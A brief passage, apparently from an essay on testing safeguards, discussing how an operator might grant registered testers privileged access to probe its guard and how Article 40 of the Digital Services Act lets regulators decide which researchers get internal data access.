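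An operator can register testers, exempt them from query limits and give them private scores and logs under contract. This exposes the guard to a few known people instead of everyone, but it also lets the operator choose its own critics. For the largest platforms and search engines, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act partly remedies this, because national regulators decide which researchers qualify for access to internal data.
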